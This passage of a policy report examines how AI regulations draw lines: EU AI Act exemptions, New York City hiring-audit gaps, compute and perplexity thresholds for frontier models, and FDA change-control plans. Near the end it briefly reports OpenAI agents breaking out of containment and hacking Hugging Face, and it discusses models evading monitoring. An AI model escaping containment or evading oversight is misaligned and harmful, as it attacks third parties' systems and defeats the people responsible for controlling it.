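People can also disagree in good faith about how the conditions apply. Under the second condition, software may flag errors in a finished decision but must not change anyone's rights or legal position. Suppose it flags an error in a refused benefit claim, and the official then grants the claim. Lawyers could disagree about whether the software performed quality control or changed the outcome.

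The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into use. According to the draft, the record should describe the system's purpose and explain why that purpose is on the high-risk list, which condition applies, and why the system does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, most of which is public. National authorities can ask for the record, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

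### What changed in 2026

The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing the guidelines, as Duball notes in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and released a draft on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding.

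The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also amended the Act itself and came into force on 27 July. It leaves the four conditions and the rule on profiling unchanged, but postpones the high-risk rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards companies could use to comply were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards had come out by then.

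The original Omnibus proposal would have ended registration for exempt systems. The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, recommended keeping it, and the final law does, but with a shorter entry. Providers previously had to give "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption and list the countries where they offered the system, according to an earlier copy of the requirements in Statewatch's *Annex II*. The current list, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, still requires providers to state the condition they rely on, but not the reasons or the countries.

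A rejected job applicant will be able to see that a company claimed a "narrow procedural task", but not why. Lawmakers considered the shorter register entry more proportionate, but providers still have to write out their reasons for the authorities, so leaving a summary out of the register saves them very little work. The Commission may add or remove conditions only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence", and thousands of published reasons would have been an easy source of it.

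### How often classifiers agree

Providers don't have to document these exemptions until December 2027, so nobody can yet study how companies use them. The available evidence comes from researchers who classified systems themselves.

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 106 AI systems used in companies. The German organisation put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in the low-risk class, and could not decide about the other 40%. The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. appliedAI discusses unclear cases in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

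The 40% does not measure how unclear the Act is today, because the researchers worked from drafts of the law. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) notes that they also did not consider the exemption in Article 6(3), which could move some systems out of the high-risk class but takes further judgment to apply. Some cases were unclear only because the researchers lacked information that the system's maker would have. The sample was also mainly industrial. It was the first batch in a collection that had grown to 641 systems by the time the database was published.

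*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the appliedAI Institute, covers 628 German AI startups. Researchers combined legal expertise with a language model's suggestions, which people then checked. They could not conclusively classify 69 of the startups (11%), and they classified 25.4% of the other 559 as high-risk. The high-risk share of the whole sample would be between 23%, if none of the 69 were high-risk, and 34%, if all were. This range is much narrower than in 2023, but the samples and methods differed, so the law may not have become any easier to apply.

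Both studies show how often the researchers could not decide, but not how often two people would reach the same answer. Two lawyers can each be certain and still disagree. To measure agreement, a rule-maker has to have several people classify the same tools independently.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged 49 more of the 286 flagged tasks to be broken than AI agents did, so the two reviews disagreed on at least 17% of those tasks.

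The overall rate of agreement can hide disagreement about the tools that matter most. Suppose a lawyer and a developer each classify the same 100 systems, and each calls 20 of them high-risk. They agree on 84 systems, calling 12 high-risk and 72 exempt. Each also calls 8 systems high-risk that the other would exempt, so they agree on only 12 of the 28 systems that at least one of them considers high-risk. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.5.

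Before a rule takes effect, a rule-maker could run this test on about 30 real tools and rewrite the passages that caused disagreements. The classifiers should include people who make or sell such tools, because they will apply the rule. A language model could be another classifier, but running the same model twice would not give two independent classifications.

### Missing audits in New York City

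New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotions. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so it doesn't show whether the tool picks good workers.

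The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives 40% of the weight to a software score and 30% each to an interview and a reference needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, it doesn't need one. The software is the same in both cases, and only the employer knows the weights.

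In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

This result doesn't show what share of the employers required to publish audits did so. It would be all of them if only those 18 used a covered tool, but fewer than one in ten if half of the 391 did. An employer that publishes nothing may use no such software, may give its output too little weight for the law to apply, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit doesn't establish a violation.

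Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected people in each group more than 80% as often as people in the most favoured group. US employment lawyers commonly use 0.8 as a warning threshold. The tools may have been that even-handed, but the published audits can't show how biased hiring tools in the city are, because an employer that received a bad result could have given the score less weight, decided that the law no longer applied and published nothing.

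The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants rarely know whether software scored them or how much the score counted, so they have little basis for a complaint. Those who do complain may not get through. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

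The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Both were outsiders with no stake in the answer, so the difference suggests how much a result can depend on who checks. The 17 cases are only potential violations because a company's website does not show how much weight the company gives a score.

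### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to make whoever claims an exemption write down the reason. A careful analysis took two days per tool in the car project described earlier, and a simple case should take much less. A record is most useful if somebody else reads it. The tools' users in that project could reject some of the supposed checks only because the analysts had written them down. New York does not require employers to record why they consider a tool exempt, so an inspector has to reconstruct the decision.

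A public register costs little more once the record exists. Exempt systems have to appear in it, so a similar register in New York would address part of the problem there. An employer using hiring software would have to publish either an audit or a claim that the law did not apply. The Commission encourages buyers to look up a system's exemption before they buy the system, which gives providers another reason to be careful.

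The EU register will still have gaps, because a company that decides its software isn't AI, or isn't meant for a listed use, does not have to register it. New York's experience also suggests that publication alone may have limited effect, since applicants may never look at the register.

Authorities can check a random sample of exemptions, including some tools that nobody registered. If 5% of exemptions are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong one. At two days each, 60 checks would take 120 working days, whether the register contains 1,000 systems or 10,000. But a small sample may not deter companies. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. If an authority checks 60 systems out of 1,000, the expected penalty would have to be roughly €670,000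 to deter a company that cares only about money from making a false claim to save €40,400. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $500, although each day of use can count separately.

Sample checks have better experimental support than the other remedies, though from a different field. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the repeat measurements may explain only part of the improvement.

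The experiment also supports using a second classifier, provided the tool's owner does not choose or pay that person directly. Having two people classify every tool would double the cost, so a second classifier makes sense mainly for tools that could cause serious harm. Two classifiers can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they rely on the same flawed guidance. They are better at finding unclear wording than at finding harm the rule's writers overlooked.

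The most expensive remedy is to treat every unclear case as high-risk. In appliedAI's 2023 sample, this would have added about 42 systems, at a total cost of €1.0 million to €1.7 million by the Commission's estimate. If one in four of them were actually high-risk, the cost per correctly added system would have been about €95,000 to €160,000. That is reasonable for software that could wrongly deny benefits to thousands of people, but too much for a program that helps a small firm choose between a few applicants a year.

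The rules for aircraft chips and medical software already use this default, which shows that an industry can work this way, but not that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The default also gives owners an incentive to call unclear cases clear, so their classifications need written reasons and occasional checks.

A regulator can reduce the burden of unclear cases by settling them as they arise. When two classifiers disagree about a tool, the regulator could treat it as covered by the rules for, say, 60 days, then decide and publish the decision with its reasons. If ten other companies have similar tools, one decision would settle all eleven cases.

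## Keeping the line in place as tools grow more capable

A published decision about a tool describes it as it was when someone examined it, and may stay on file after the supplier updates the tool or people start using it for new tasks. A line can also fail because it relies on a number, such as the amount of computation used to train an AI model, that no longer reflects what new tools can do.

### New parts in an exempt tool

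In August 2025, Microsoft began testing a function called COPILOT in Excel. A user types an instruction into a cell, such as sorting customer comments into praise and complaints, and a language model fills in the answers. Microsoft advised against using the function for work that needs accurate or reproducible results. A company that exempts spreadsheets with fewer than 20 formulas from validation would count the instruction as one formula.

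The spreadsheet would lose Colorado's exemption but could keep California's if a person still made the decision. It might also stay outside the US bank guidance, though the guidance would then exclude it as generative AI rather than as simple arithmetic.

Such a change is easiest to notice by reassessing the tool's complexity, since anyone who counts the inputs again will find that one of them is now free text. Familiarity doesn't help, because the program has the same name and looks the same as it did last year. The failure record has to start again, at least for the part that changed.

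An exemption that relies on users to catch errors can weaken even as the tool improves. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 10 outputs and its users, who expect mistakes, catch 90% of them. Of every 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, 10 get through. An update then cuts the error rate to 1 in 1,000. Someone who reads 20 outputs a day now sees an error about once in 50 working days, and may stop looking. If users catch only 10% of the errors, about one still gets through per 1,000 outputs. The new version is safer, but its safety depends almost entirely on the tool's accuracy, which nobody has validated.

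### More users and new uses

People use good tools more, which can increase the total harm even as the error rate falls. The tool in the earlier cost example made 10 errors in 10,000 uses. If an update halves that rate and the company then introduces the tool in every office, bringing its use to 500,000 times a year, it will make 250 errors a year. A decision to exempt the tool from validation because of its small scale would then be out of date.

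New uses for a tool are harder to spot than growth in its capabilities. An office might exempt a writing assistant from validation because staff use it to tidy up internal emails. A few months later, someone uses it to answer letters from people whose benefits have stopped, and its mistakes can now cost those people money. Nobody has installed or bought anything, so the purchasing department has no reason to review the tool again.

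Lawmakers can't list the uses of general-purpose AI models in advance, so some have based the line on how much computation went into training a model.

### Counting the operations used in training

Training compute is the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations that a computer performs while training a model. For a common type of language model, a rough estimate is

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,*

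where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also apply these requirements to a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or its number of business users, and can change the threshold itself.

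California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. The strictest duties in both states apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

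The 10²⁶ figure came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. No publicly known model had reached it at the time, and outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10²⁵. The US line was therefore meant for the next generation of models, while the EU's was low enough to include the strongest existing models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the number.

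Compute has two advantages as a criterion. Developers can calculate it before training starts, whereas they can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. A compute threshold also exempts most small firms, because large training runs are expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ cost about $140 million.

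### Strong models below the line

A line drawn at a fixed amount of computation stops tracking ability as developers get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 10²⁵ after 15 months. After two years, the $140 million training run would cost about $4 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

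On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training.

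Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶ operations. If one does, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because training a single model above the line is enough. But the duty to publish a report when releasing a model applies only to frontier models, so a strong model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be exempt, even if it outperformed every model that was above the line a year earlier.

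Kaplan also writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Compute is therefore an objective measure only for people who can see the developer's records. A regulator who relied on outside estimates might have thought the line was working.

Lowering the line would cover more strong models but also more small developers. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a proposed line at 10²⁵ FLOPs would raise costs for smaller developers and favour well-funded ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's figures show that a model can advance the frontier with less than a tenth of that compute.

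Sacks is right about the cost, but small developers also benefit most from better efficiency. If a model that once cost $140 million to train can do serious harm, so can an equally capable one that costs $4 million. A lawmaker who wants to spare small firms can do so openly with a revenue threshold and let the other threshold follow capability.

Some proposed international agreements would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters, but backslashN worries that better efficiency may soon let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

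### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds have mostly proposed them only as a first filter, which can be crude if a second step corrects it. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use training compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and base the safety requirements on other evidence.

The second step can correct only false alarms, however, because it examines only the models that the first step flags. Suppose developers release 40 models in a year, 8 of which could do serious harm. A line that flags 10 models, including 5 of the 8, leaves 3 dangerous models unexamined. A lower line that flags 25 models, including all 8, requires 15 more reviews. The first line should therefore be low, and the first review should take little effort. A line set in 2023 may no longer be low enough by 2026.

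There is also an argument for leaving the number alone. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown wrote in 2023 that better efficiency lets more people reach a given level of ability but also lets the biggest spenders go further. The biggest spenders will then usually discover a new danger first, which gives society some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. A fixed line would still cover the biggest spenders, but only if the models at the frontier stay above it, and some of Anthropic's did not.

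Lawmakers foresaw part of the problem. The AI Act's recitals say that the threshold should change as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the decision about which companies the law should cover is among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

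If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a threshold that lawmakers review annually and then take a year to amend could be 36 times too high before it changes. They could avoid the delay by writing the adjustment into the law, for instance by lowering the threshold each year in line with a public body's estimate of efficiency gains. They could also require a review of any model that reaches either the compute threshold or a set score on agreed tests.

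Moving the line would still leave other gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

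### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that better training methods can't circumvent so easily. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Testers can then show the model text it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln(probability). Perplexity, which is lower for better models, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

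On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use perplexity to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits that would require safeguards before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

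If a developer learns to train the same model with a sixth of the computation, the model may fall below a line based on compute, but its perplexity stays the same. A line based on perplexity therefore avoids the weakness that Anthropic's figures showed in compute.

Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity misses what happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can greatly increase a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives these figures, with ability measured on Anthropic's own index:

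| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic saw the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

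The gap between perplexity and capability was wide for a long time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet capabilities improved quickly in that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be more informative now than it was in 2025.

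Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the perplexity measurement. Under a limit, a developer gains by making its model look worse, which is easier than making it look better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero. An auditor would spot that trick at once. Subtler tricks might involve the choice of training data or how text is split into tokens, and it may be unclear which of these choices count as cheating.

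Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare, because each company measures loss with its own code and test data. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve this fairly easily with one shared set of test text.

A third objection is that developers under a limit might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, says the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this worry because someone could leak or steal the unused methods, or a company could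 break the agreement and get ahead.

Even so, Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal. They expect that a limit would slow development somewhat, that people would notice the worst cheating, and that developers could add other measures later. Their argument is about pacing the whole industry, where a partly effective limit is better than none. It doesn't carry over to exempting models from checks. A low loss is a good reason to examine a model closely, but o3 shows that a model with a high loss can need examination too.

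Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but they are slower and more expensive to take, and the first two require a finished model. Tests of ability also need reliable graders, and the AI models that judged research proposals did not reliably get better at it as they became more capable. A sensible arrangement would use compute before training, loss after pretraining, and tests of ability before release, with any one of the three enough to require a closer look.

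### Approving changes in advance

If every update to a tool required a new validation, suppliers would have a reason to leave known faults in place. For medical devices, the FDA has tried to avoid this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in December 2022. The manufacturer describes its planned changes when it first submits the device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

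Under FDA's guidance, a plan for changing an AI-enabled device should have three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second is a protocol for making the changes, including the data, retraining method, tests and results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Changes must keep the device within its intended use.

Suppose a program flags possible fractures in X-rays of adults' wrists. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it every year on images from new hospitals, as long as the new version finds at least 95% of the fractures in 1,000 images not used to train it. If a version misses that target, the manufacturer keeps the old one. A program that diagnosed bone cancer from the same images would need a new submission.

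Such a plan needs to guard against unfit versions passing by luck. If each unfit version has a 5% chance of passing the test and the manufacturer tries 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test images for each one.

Small losses can add up. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, the tenth update could be ten points worse than the version that FDA reviewed. Comparing every version with the original prevents this. Congress took a similar precaution for predicates, the older devices that manufacturers cite to get new ones cleared. If a device has a plan for later changes, another manufacturer can cite only the version that FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan.

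The AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

### Keeping the tool fixed

Drug manufacturing rules in the EU have moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The draft covered AI in critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these tasks, it accepted only deterministic models that don't learn during use. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or large language models for critical tasks, but could use them for other tasks if qualified staff made sure the output was suitable.

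Changes are much easier to detect in a deterministic tool. A company can store 50 inputs with their outputs and rerun them every morning, and a single different output proves that something has changed. If a tool's answers vary from run to run, the company has to compare error rates instead. Telling a version that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time takes about 430 cases each, at the usual statistical standards.

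A fixed tool can still become unfit when its inputs change. If a camera system that inspects tablets was trained on pictures taken under one kind of lamp, a new lamp could make good tablets look cracked. The draft therefore also called for companies to monitor whether new inputs still resemble the ones they tested the model on.

A company that freezes its tool keeps an older model while better ones appear. This is probably a small drawback for inspecting tablets, where the task hardly changes from year to year. A fraud detection program has to adapt as criminals change their methods, so a plan for approved changes would suit it better than a ban on change.

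### Triggers for a payroll spreadsheet

A company doesn't need a regulator to do something similar. The company with the payroll spreadsheet, for example, could exempt it for one use, calculating take-home pay for its 250 employees in one country, and attach these revalidation triggers:

| What happens | What the payroll office must do |
|---|---|
| The government changes a tax rate | Enter the new rate and recalculate 20 payslips by hand before payday |
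| Someone changes a formula | Do the same, choosing payslips that the formula affects |
| Someone adds a macro, an add-in or an AI function | Suspend the exemption until someone removes or validates it |
| Overtime rises from 1% to 5% of payslips | Recalculate every overtime payslip for the next year |
| The company hires staff in another country | Validate the calculation for that country before using it |
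| Someone wants to use the results for pensions or redundancy pay | Treat this as a new use without an exemption |
| The number of employees passes 500 | Reconsider how much harm an error could do |
| An employee reports an underpayment, and it proves real | Find the cause and check everyone it could affect |
| A second real underpayment occurs within 12 months | End the exemption |
| The office stops logging complaints, or staff stop receiving payslips | End the exemption |
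| Three years pass | Let the exemption lapse unless someone reviews and renews it |

The row on tax rates works like one of FDA's plans, because the company knows the change will come and has already decided how to test it. The exemption therefore continues.

The limit of two underpayments follows from the error rate the company accepts. If that rate is 1 in 10,000 payslips, the company, which issues 3,000 a year, would make at least one error in about 26% of years but two or more in only about 4%. Ending the exemption after one underpayment would too often remove it from a spreadsheet that meets the accepted rate, while waiting for a third would leave a bad spreadsheet in use for longer.

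The row on complaints ends the exemption even if nobody has touched the spreadsheet, because the exemption relies on employees reporting mistakes.

Someone also has to notice each trigger. Staff will know about a new country, but they may not know that a colleague edited a formula or that a software update changed how Excel rounds. The office can keep a locked copy of the spreadsheet and have a script compare its formulas with the working version every month. It can also run 20 old payslips through the current version before each payday and check that the results match to the cent.

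Each trigger takes staff time, so the list should leave out changes that can't affect pay. If correcting a column heading required 20 hand calculations, staff would soon stop reporting changes. At five minutes per payslip, the checks for a tax change take under two hours. A company that changed its formulas every week would spend more than 80 hours a year on checks, and might do better to validate the spreadsheet fully and then stop changing it.
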